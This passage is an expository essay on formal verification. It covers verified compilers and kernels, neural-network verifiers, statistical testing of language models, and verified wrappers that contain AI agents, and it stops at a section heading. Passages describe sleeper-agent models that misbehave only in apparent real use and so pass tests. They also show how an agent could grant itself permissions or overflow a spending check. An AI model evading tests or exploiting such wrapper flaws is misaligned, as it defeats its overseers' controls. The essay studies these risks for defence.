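Other passes add or remove steps. If a pass removes instructions that do nothing, some source steps match no compiled step. If a source program did nothing forever, each of its steps would match zero compiled steps, so compiled code that was stuck would wrongly pass the check.

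Leroy attaches a measure to each source state, for example the number of do-nothing instructions before the next real one. The measure must fall whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled code doesn't. Because the measure is a whole number that can't go below zero, the source program can't run forever while the compiled code does nothing.

### Fourteen passes and one theorem

In 2009, the verified part of CompCert had 14 passes, which translated a program from a subset of C through eight intermediate languages to PowerPC assembly code. One pass replaced C's loops with a single simpler kind, another chose machine instructions, and another assigned registers. Some neighbouring languages differed very little. Cminor, for instance, was much like the language before it but lacked the operator that takes a variable's address.

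Each pass has its own proof. Suppose one pass translates S into an intermediate program I, and the next translates I into C. If S never performs an undefined operation, I has only behaviours that S has, so I never performs one either. The guarantee for the second pass therefore applies, so C has only behaviours that I has, and thus only behaviours that S has. Repeating this argument combines the proofs for any number of passes into one theorem about the whole compiler.

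Developers of a verified compiler can add or change an optimisation pass by proving only that pass correct, as long as its input and output languages stay the same. This requires them to give every intermediate language an exact mathematical meaning. Even then, Leroy found that several translations that textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

According to CompCert's current manual, the compiler has 15 passes. The theorem is in CompCert's *Module Compiler*, which chains together 21 simulations, six of them for steps that compiler options can switch off. The chain starts from a version of C with a fixed order of evaluation. A general theorem then reverses the direction of the result, so that everything the compiled code does is guaranteed to match a behaviour of the source. A last proof shows that C allows this fixed order.

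### Which properties carry over

Refinement is useful partly because people can prove further properties of the abstract description, which is much simpler than the code, and conclude that the code has them too. For example, it is easy to prove that in the specification, which uses sets, check(f) returns "yes" only if someone has added f and not removed it since. The program with bits refines the specification, so the same is true of the program. The seL4 team proved integrity this way, without reasoning about the C code again.

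This works for any property that must hold in every possible run, provided that the descriptions represent what the property is about. For example, a proof about seL4's specification can't establish a maximum time for a call, because the specification doesn't represent time.

Claims that something is possible also don't carry over from the specification to the program. The specification allows pick() to return 7 when P is {3, 7}, but the program never does.

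Confidentiality does not carry over from the specification to the implementation, because it depends on comparing runs. If a kernel lets one bit of a password decide which thread runs first, the specification still allows each individual run. The leak appears only when one compares two runs in which that bit differs.

Toby Murray and colleagues dealt with this in the confidentiality proof they published in 2013. Their definition is roughly as follows. Suppose two states s and t look the same to a program p, and also agree on everything else that p has permission to learn about. Then

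every state that can follow s looks the same to p as every state that can follow t

This must hold even if s and t are the same state. So a specification that allows two outcomes p could tell apart, such as the specification of pick(), violates the definition even if no secret influences the choice.

This strict definition does carry over to the code, because the code can produce only outcomes that the specification allows, and the proof has already compared all of those with one another.

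Nearly half of the total effort went into changing the abstract specification so that it left open no choice that programs could observe. It still leaves open some choices that programs never see, such as which internal identifier the kernel gives to a program's memory.

The proof also exposed ways to leak information that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A program accesses an object in the kernel by holding a capability, a kind of token, and the kernel deletes the object when the last capability for it disappears. A program that gave up its own capability could therefore find out whether another program still held one. The theorem in the 2013 paper, also titled *seL4*, assumes that whoever sets up the system keeps a spare copy of each capability that crosses a boundary between isolated programs, out of every program's reach, so that no program can delete the last one. The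 theorem also assumes that all interrupts except the timer's are off, so device drivers have to keep checking their devices for events.

These proofs don't automatically apply to a new type of processor, because part of the kernel is different. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which completed the security proofs for that version. According to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), the work had to cover kernel objects that the earlier security proofs did not include, such as virtual processors.

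### What the method needs from a system

A refinement proof needs a description of what the system is meant to do at every level from the specification to the code. For seL4, people wrote these descriptions at three levels. For CompCert, they defined what a program means in each of its ten languages. Trained weights come with no such description. A proof that software computes the network faithfully would use the weights themselves as the specification.

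The steps between levels also have to be small enough for someone to find the relation R. Splitting seL4's proof in two let the team deal with the design separately from the details of C, and each of CompCert's passes changes only one aspect of a program. A neural network also computes its output in many small steps, layer by layer, but nobody decided what the numbers after the fortieth layer should represent, so there is no intermediate specification to relate them to.

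Finally, a person or program has to state the invariants for the proof. The designers of seL4 knew its invariants, but nobody knows those of a large trained network. Software can calculate limits on the size of each unit's output, but these limits don't explain why the network gives good answers when it does.

The ordinary code around a model has everything the method needs. The list of permitted files is a realistic example. Its specification takes a few lines, the relation between sets and bits is obvious, and a version that stored the files in a list would need only one simple invariant. The agent that uses it can be arbitrarily complex, because the proof covers every possible sequence of calls.

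But the proof shows only that check(f) gives the right answer for the current set P. It would still hold if the agent could call add(f) to give itself permission to open any file, or if it could open files without anyone calling check(f). To rule these out, the developers need to prove that the rest of the software lets only the user change P and sends every attempt to open a file through the check.

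## Proving properties of the trained network itself

A trained network has no design to refine, so a proof about it has to start from its parameters. A program called a network verifier takes the parameters, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output over that range. These bounds serve the same purpose as the invariants in the seL4 proof, except that the verifier computes them again for each claim and nobody has to understand the network. The bounds are often too loose to prove the claim, and tightening them can take a very long time.

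### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x, between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 2)

y = h₁ − h₂

The claim is that the output y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each neuron separately. Since x is at most 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2. Since 2x − 2 lies between −6 and 2, h₂ also lies between 0 and 2. So y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The calculation allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 at the same time, although h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and then h₂ is 2 as well.

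A case split on the second neuron proves the claim:

- If 2x − 2 ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and x ≤ 1. So h₁ is at most 1, and y is too.
- If 2x − 2 ≥ 0, then x ≥ 1 and both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged. So y = x − (2x − 2) = 2 − x, which is at most 1.

Every x falls under one of the two cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs. But a network with n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is too many to check even for a few hundred neurons unless the verifier can handle most of them together.

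### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

A verifier can get better bounds without splitting by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −2 and 2, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the line that joins its two ends, so

h₁ ≤ (x + 2)/2

From below, any line of the form

h₂ ≥ a(2x − 2), with a between 0 and 1

is valid. Subtracting the second from the first gives y ≤ (x + 2)/2 − a(2x − 2). With a = 0, the right-hand side can still reach 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With a = ¼, the x cancels out and y ≤ 1.5 for every input. No other value of a does better.

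This method, called linear relaxation, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it runs fast on graphics processors. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts slopes like *a* automatically to get the tightest bound it can. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a good compromise between speed and precision. A zonotope expresses every value in terms of shared unknowns. For example, if x = 2e, where e lies between −1 and 1, then 2x − 2 = 4e − 2, and the shared e shows that the two values rise together.

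A bound of 1.5 still doesn't prove that y ≤ 1, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. It picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, makes one case for each sign, and calculates new bounds for both. It drops the cases in which the bounds prove the claim and splits the others again. If it finds an actual input that violates the claim, it stops and reports that input. This procedure is called branch-and-bound, and nearly all the leading verifiers combine it with some form of relaxation.

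Only neurons whose input can change sign within the given range need splitting, so the difficulty depends on the number of these unstable neurons more than on the size of the network. For example, a tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons without changing the function it computes, and this makes the same claim harder to prove.

### What happened with ACAS Xu

Each of the 45 networks in the experimental collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Katz and colleagues checked their ten properties in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex:

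| Property | Claim | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is not the worst-rated option | False for 35 networks, proved for 1 |
| 3 and 4 | If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is not "clear of conflict" (3 covers approaching aircraft, 4 covers slower ones flying away) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
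| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | The network gives a particular piece of advice in a particular situation | Proved, for one network each |
| 7 | If the aircraft are far apart in altitude, the network never advises a sharp turn | No answer, for one network |
| 8 | If they are far apart in altitude and the last advice was a gentle left turn, the network advises that turn again or "clear of conflict" | False, for one network |

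Later verifiers found a counterexample to property 7 as well. Where property 2 fails, a network gives "clear of conflict" its worst rating even though the other aircraft is far away and slow. This might cause an unnecessary turn but is unlikely to cause a collision. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of their tests of properties 3 and 4. The system uses those three when the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for at least a minute, and "clear of conflict" can then be reasonable advice.

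Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. ACAS Xu is now one of the standard tests in an annual competition for network verifiers, which limits each check to 116 seconds.

### The verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 questions, each of which asked whether a given network satisfies a given claim. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limits averaged a little over two minutes. The questions included:

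| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Questions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Labelling small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Labelling small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Labelling large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 pixels | 18 | about 20 min |

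The 94% isn't an estimate of how often verification works in general. Almost a third of the questions were about the tiny sentence classifiers, and the tools' developers voted on which sets of questions to include in the main track. But the people who proposed the questions sometimes removed the easy ones. The results on large networks are also less impressive than the parameter counts suggest. Some questions about VGGNet-16 let only one pixel change, and the image generators in one set, which have up to 68 million parameters, have only five inputs each.

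Branching, which splits a problem into cases, made a great difference to the number of proofs. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs.

Six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to verify are a better guide to the current limits. The most accurate one trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel labels 58% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 35% of all the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN could also prove that no such change alters the label. For changes of at most 2/255, the best-certified network reaches 84% and 66%. Even with this training and 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier reached no answer in 2,994 of 60,000 cases.

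Network sizes have not grown recently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) record in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the largest network and the transformers were already at their 2026 sizes in the 2025 competition. But writing a verifier has become much easier. Two people made Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with 3,108 answers, in two months by having Claude Code write it.

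### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. (A tool called Agate had 955, at least partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.)

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But if a tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers usually find out only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so they include some questions with known answers. One set encodes 3-SAT problems as networks, much as an earlier proof did to show that verification is NP-complete. Another contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss.

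A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Omri Isac and colleagues showed how to do this in 2022. The proof lists the cases and, for each one, the numbers by which to multiply the known inequalities so that they add up to the desired bound. For the two-neuron network, the bound y ≤ 1.5 follows from three inequalities:

h₁ ≤ (x + 2)/2, h₂ ≥ 2x − 2 and h₂ ≥ 0

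The multipliers are 1, ¼ and ¾. The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every input. Ladner and colleagues would like the competition to eventually require such proofs. A proof with millions of cases would be long, but it would remove most of the verifier from the trusted base.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks. A ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed parameters, but attention also multiplies them by each other, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The errors also compound from layer to layer. If each layer made the bounds 1.5 times too wide, they would be about 130 times too wide after the 12 layers of GPT-2 (2019) and about 10¹⁴ times too wide after the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

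The competition's image-classifying transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Llama 3.3 70B, which is far from the largest language model in use, has about 900,000 times as many parameters. It is still about 1,000 times larger than the biggest of the competition's image generators, some of which also contain transformers.

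The sentence classifiers come closest to a practical claim about language. One of them detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the sentence from those numbers. Researchers generate paraphrases of a sentence, convert them all, and draw the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a paraphrase the researchers didn't generate may lie outside the box.

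Researchers have also tried to prove properties of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that for 20 of 50 text samples, the model's prediction of the next piece of text stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. These changes are probably too small to correspond to any different text. The method also relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 2, they found no wrong results in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method is always right.

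*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents a formal proof about a model of the same size, but only for the task of closing quotation marks on a fixed set of inputs. The proof applies to a mechanism that the researchers built into the model, not to the one GPT-2 had learned. They also found that the claim fails on an input outside the fixed set.

I know of no sound proof of a useful property of a whole language model of the kind people use today.

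### Using interpretability to supply the missing design

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. If it succeeded, it could supply the intermediate description that refinement needs and trained networks lack. Gross and colleagues tested this idea on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

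The models have a single attention layer and no other layers. Their task is to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, so testing a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this becomes impractical for longer lists.

A shorter proof uses the algorithm the models have learned, which is to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. One can then work out how badly the other numbers could interfere by checking combinations of three numbers, of which there are 64³ (about 262,000), instead of every list. This proved a lower bound on accuracy of about 95%, when the true figure was above 99%. Still shorter proofs relied on simpler descriptions of the model and generally gave weaker bounds.

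*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a program takes a model's parameters and a proposed explanation of the model, and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, so users don't have to trust the explanation. A wrong explanation does make the bound poor, so the method is also a good test of whether an explanation is right.

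The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the parameters exactly, and the differences look like random noise. Suppose there are 100 such differences, each able to change a result by 0.1 in either direction. They would mostly cancel out, typically changing the result by about 1. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which would change it by 10. In a deeper model, errors like these would feed into one another. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens, which would not be proofs.

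Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, in about a third of the time it would take to try every input. This is real progress on toy problems. However, both tasks have a known right answer for every input and few enough inputs to try them all, and neither is true of a language model.

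Researchers usually study a language model through a stand-in, a second network trained to imitate part of the model using "features" that people can interpret, such as one that responds to mentions of disease. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound the difference between GPT-2 and such stand-ins when words are replaced with synonyms. The difference was larger in later layers, where they judged it too large for meaningful interpretation. Training a stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proved bound by about 90% in the layer they tried. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest.

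The verification covered one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet handle the whole of GPT-2. It also relied on input ranges for each layer that were estimated from examples rather than proved, so the results don't combine into a guarantee about the whole model.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped making a full explanation of a model their main goal. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for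 signs of misbehaviour.

A partial explanation of a model can be very useful for monitoring, since a monitor that catches most problems is better than none. It is much less useful for a proof, which has to assume worst-case behaviour from every part of the model the explanation leaves out. Compact proofs of the behaviour of large language models therefore seem unlikely in the near future.

### Exact bounds on the probability of an answer

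It is easier to prove bounds on the probability that a language model will break a rule on a given prompt. The exact probability of any complete answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its successive tokens. *BEAVER* (2025) uses this to bound the total probability of all answers that obey a rule.

Suppose the rule is that the answer must not contain any digits. Before any calculation, the probability of obeying it could be anything from 0 to 1. BEAVER then looks at the possible first pieces of text:

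- "No." has probability 0.7 and ends the answer. It obeys the rule, so the lower bound rises to 0.7.
- "555" has probability 0.1 and breaks the rule, whatever comes next. The upper bound falls to 0.9.
- "Call" has probability 0.2 and could go either way.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished answer, so it next looks at what can follow "Call". If half of the probability of "Call" goes to answers that end without a digit and a quarter to answers that continue with a digit, the bounds become 0.8 and 0.85. The bounds are correct at every stage, so the search can stop at any time.

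The method works for rules that stay broken once an answer breaks them, such as a ban on revealing personal data or a required format. A program must also be able to check the rule, which again excludes honesty. For long answers, the lower bound would rise very slowly. Even if the most likely piece had a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely answer of 100 pieces would have a probability of only about 0.003%. Each calculation also covers only one prompt.

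### Confidence intervals from testing

The alternative is to sample answers and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from some distribution D and the model answers all of them acceptably. If its true failure rate on D were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

The probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts is 5% when the failure rate p is 0.30%, and lower for any higher p. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.30%. For n prompts without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If one of the 1,000 answers had been bad, the limit would have been about 0.47%.

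This is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which a 2026 method called C³LLM uses for whole conversations. According to *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), the method reveals failure rates that single-prompt tests miss. One reason to expect this is that a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 0.3% per answer would mean that almost 6% of 20-answer conversations contain a failure.

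A limit of 0.30% may not be good enough, because a service that handles a million such prompts a day could still give 3,000 bad answers. The interval is also valid only if the testers decide in advance how many prompts to use and report the result whatever it is. If a company tests 20 models that each fail 0.3% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets through 1,000 prompts without a failure. Other intervals remain valid even if testers keep checking the results and stop when they like. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to decide, for each prompt, whether Llama 3.3 70B gives wrong answers too often.

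The guarantee holds only for prompts drawn from D. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in a certain language, and 1 in 10,000 prompts in D is in that language. The model then has a 90% chance of passing the test, and the conclusion that it fails at most 0.30% of the time is correct for D. But if the model is deployed in a country where a tenth of prompts are in that language, it will fail at least 10% of the time there.

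If the distribution of prompts changes but no prompt becomes more than k times as likely as it was in D, the failure rate can't become more than k times as high. With k = 10, the limit of 0.30% becomes 3%. This adjustment doesn't help against an attacker who searches for the rare failures. Even an attacker who picks prompts at random has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts against a model that fails 0.3% of the time.

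The model may also behave differently outside the test. Moon and Varshney cite experiments on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only when the input suggests they are in real use. If D contains no such inputs, the model will pass no matter how many prompts the testers draw from D.

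## Putting the AI inside a verified wrapper

It is much easier to prove something about the software that carries out an AI system's decisions than about the network that makes them. A *verified wrapper* is software that has been proved correct and that blocks forbidden actions by an unproved component before they affect the world. The proof does not depend on what the component does. This is the lesson from seL4 that applies most directly to AI, because seL4 already treats every program it runs as an unproved component.

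### Programs that can do anything

A kernel's developers can't know which programs people will run on it. As described earlier, the proof in *seL4* therefore allows for a program changing any memory it can access in any way and making any call it could make to the kernel, so the theorems cover well-behaved, buggy and malicious programs.

A program's rights still limit what it can do. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a theorem called authority confinement, which guarantees that no program can gain more rights than the system's access policy gives it. It complements integrity, the theorem that protects other programs' data. Suppose program A's only right over program B is to send it messages. Then A can fill B's message buffer and wake B up, but it can't change anything else in B or acquire further rights over B.

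Neither theorem covers what B does with the messages. If A is an AI agent and B makes a payment whenever A requests one, A can spend all the money without breaking the kernel's rules. The program that receives an agent's requests therefore needs a proof of its own.

### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4's isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

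*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers first spent six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

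The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted language whose programs can't corrupt memory. They proved that the quadcopter discards any radio message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The attackers again had six weeks and all the source code, but this time they couldn't break in.

The next test is more relevant to AI, because the attackers started inside the vehicle's software. Each vehicle had one computer for flying and another for communications and the camera. Engineers used seL4 on the second computer to separate the security-critical code from a copy of Linux that ran unverified camera software. The attackers received full administrator rights in the Linux compartment, so they could run any code there. After six weeks, they had not escaped the compartment or disrupted either vehicle's flight. When they attacked the quadcopter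 in the air, they destroyed the camera software, but everything needed for flying kept working.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

The isolation worked because of how the engineers had divided the software. On the quadcopter, a small trusted component checked the credentials of each command, and nothing else could send messages to the flight computer. The Linux compartment could send messages to this component but couldn't read its memory, which held the cryptographic keys. According to Klein and colleagues, the worst that attackers in the helicopter's camera compartment could do was send false data to the program managing the mission. That program therefore had to check whatever it received.

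Klein and colleagues had proofs about the kernel and about parts of the process that sets up the compartments. They argued only informally that the proven properties keep an attacker from influencing the flight, so the evidence that the whole vehicle is secure also rests on the attackers' failure in the tests. Those tests excluded radio jamming, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Still, the results are impressive given that most of the code was unverified. Boeing's own engineers, who had no training in formal methods, did most of the work on the helicopter.

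The camera software was easy to contain because the vehicle could fly without it. If an AI system flies the vehicle, its decisions have to reach the motors, and isolation alone can't make them safe. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers added a monitor that overrides any other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. Engineers have built more general monitors for learned controllers.

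### Simplex

The Simplex design dates from the 1990s and has three parts: an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple trusted fallback such as emergency braking, and a monitor that chooses between them. The untrusted controller proposes an action in every cycle. The monitor lets the action through if it is known to be safe, and otherwise switches to the fallback. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

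The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed. The vehicle in the earlier braking example, which brakes at 5 m/s², can stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres. Suppose it receives a new decision every half second, and the controller proposes accelerating from 20 m/s at 2 m/s². The vehicle would cover 10.25 metres before the next decision and then need 44.1 metres to stop from 21 m/s. The monitor must refuse the proposal unless the road is clear for at least 54.35 metres.

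A proof about a Simplex system has to show that the fallback keeps the system safe from any state inside the boundary, and that no permitted action can take the system outside the boundary before the next check. Both claims depend on a model of how the vehicle moves. The safety of the whole system then rests on the monitor and fallback, as Bohrer, Tan and colleagues point out in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019). These are simpler than the controller, and engineers can often keep them when the controller changes. How often the fallback takes over depends on how closely the controller approaches the boundary.

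### Shields

Engineers using Simplex have to find the boundary themselves. A *shield* is a monitor that a program computes from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that uses operators such as "always" and "until". In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

Suppose a tank holds 10 litres. In each second, the level rises by 1 or 2 litres if the inlet valve is open, and falls by 0 or 1 litre if it is closed. The rule is

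always (0 ≤ level ≤ 10), and after every switch the valve stays put for at least 3 seconds

The program first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. The shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state.

In this example, the shield lets the valve open only when the tank holds at most 4 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 8 litres, and the tank could overflow in the next second. The shield also closes the valve if the level reaches 9 litres, whatever the controller proposes.

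The computation proves that the rule holds forever with any controller, as long as the model describes the flow correctly. If the pipe sometimes delivers 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. The model also has to be small enough to compute with. A straightforward search through a model with 50 yes-or-no variables would consider about 10¹⁵ states. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded learners kept to the rules even during training, when an unshielded learner would try dangerous actions. A shield intervenes only when a proposed action could lead to a marked state, so it may rarely intervene once the controller has learned to avoid such actions.

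### ModelPlex and VeriPhy

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a list of states doesn't describe them well. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives monitors from proofs about differential equations. The user first proves, in the proof assistant KeYmaera X, that a model of the controller and its surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then automatically produces conditions to check while the real system runs, along with a proof that they are sufficient.

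Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give the example of a small robot driving towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The model allows the controller to choose any speed v up to V if the obstacle is far enough away, and to stop at any time. ModelPlex produces two main checks. The first is for the controller's decision:

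(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0

The second is for the physical world. If t is the time since the last decision and d is the new distance, it requires

0 ≤ t ≤ ε and d ≥ v(ε − t)

With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the controller may keep driving if the obstacle is at least 5.5 cm away. Suppose the obstacle is 10 cm away and the controller chooses 20 cm/s. After 0.2 seconds, the model predicts a distance of 6 cm. The second check requires only 0.4 cm, which is enough to avoid a collision before the next decision is due. The check leaves room for imprecise sensors but detects any departure from the model that could make the proof inapplicable.

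The robot stops if either check fails. The proof guarantees that the robot will be safe if the first check fails, but not if the second does, because the obstacle may be rushing towards it. Mitsch and Platzer note that no fallback can be proved safe without some limit on how far reality departs from the model.

These checks can't run on a computer exactly as written. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that they use real numbers, which computers can only approximate. VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. If the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, for example, the condition d ≥ 5.5 is "unknown", which the wrapper treats as a failure. VeriPhy then writes the wrapper in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. A chain of theorems from the differential equations to the machine code proves that the robot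 hasn't hit anything as long as the program reports no departure from the model.

The chain depends on the sensors because the proof assumes exact measurements. The real distance sensor could be off by 3 cm and detected only about 94% of obstacles, so the researchers left a margin of about 3 cm to compensate. They also assume that the untrusted controller can't write to the wrapper's memory, which a kernel such as seL4 could ensure. In one test, the controller was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The wrapper took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare.

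In their 2019 study, Bohrer and colleagues used the method on a simulated car that has to follow a planned path. They proved that the car obeys the speed limit set for each point on the path whenever it is within a set distance of that point. They also proved that the wrapper always leaves the car a way to reach the next point. Avoiding collisions is left to the planner, which must choose a clear path. They recorded how often each check failed with several automatic controllers and with human drivers:

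| Course | Controller check failed (automatic) | Controller check failed (human) | Physics check failed (automatic) | Physics check failed (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns at medium speed | 0.1–0.5% | 1.1% | 8–37% | 41% |
| Tight turns at low speed | 1.0–4.7% | 3.6% | 4–19% | 21% |
| Wide curves at high speed | 0.2% | 0.3% | 66% | 48% |

The wrapper seldom had to overrule a controller. The physics check failed much more often, because the proof used a simpler model of driving than the simulator did. The researchers saw no safety violations, but on the fast course the proof didn't apply most of the time. A wider tolerance around the path would make the check fail less often but would weaken the guarantee. The problem would be much smaller for an agent that works with files and payments, because its wrapper doesn't have to predict physical motion.

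### Containment verification

In 2026, Moon and Varshney published a method they call containment verification, which treats AI agents the way seL4 treats programs. Their wrapper is the agent framework, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its actions. They work in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and represent the AI as a procedure with no code. The procedure is specified only to return a typed action, so Dafny has to prove that the policy holds for every action the AI could return.

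The theorem concerns two state machines that accept the same actions, a specification and an implementation. Each step produces an event, which is either an effect on the outside world or, if the wrapper rejects the action, no effect. The theorem has two premises:

1. In the specification, every event obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
2. The implementation refines the specification by forward simulation, and whenever the specification's event in a matching step obeys the policy, so does the implementation's.

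It follows that every event in the implementation obeys the policy. For any sequence of actions, each step of the implementation has a matching step in the specification, by the second premise. The event in that matching step obeys the policy, by the first premise, so the implementation's event does too. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI chose its actions, so it also covers an AI that chooses them at random or has been planning an attack for weeks.

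### A spending limit worked through

Suppose an agent may spend at most £1,000 a day. It has two actions, `pay(payee, amount)` and `wait()`. The specification records the total S that the agent has spent today, which starts at 0. The policy allows a payment of a pounds only if

a > 0 and S + a ≤ 1,000

Under the specification, when the agent requests an allowed payment, the wrapper makes it and adds *a* to *S*. If the payment is rejected or the agent calls `wait()`, the wrapper does nothing. This establishes the first premise, since a payment occurs only after the condition has passed.

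The condition a > 0 is easy to forget. Without it, the agent could ask to pay −£5,000. If the bank ignored this request but the wrapper still subtracted 5,000 from S, the agent could then spend £6,000. The proof would still be valid, because S would never exceed 1,000, so a person would have to notice that S no longer represents the money spent.

Suppose the implementation stores S and a as 32-bit integers and checks the condition exactly as written. If S is 500 and the agent asks to pay £2,147,483,647, the sum is too large to store. On most processors it wraps around to a negative number, which is less than 1,000, so the wrapper makes the payment. A tester or an ordinary agent might never request such an amount, but a Dafny proof has to cover every amount, so Dafny can't prove the second premise.

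The programmer can fix this by checking a ≤ 1,000 − S instead. The subtraction never overflows if S is between 0 and 1,000, so the proof needs this range as an invariant. The invariant holds because S starts at 0 and each allowed payment raises it to at most 1,000.

### The PocketFlow proof

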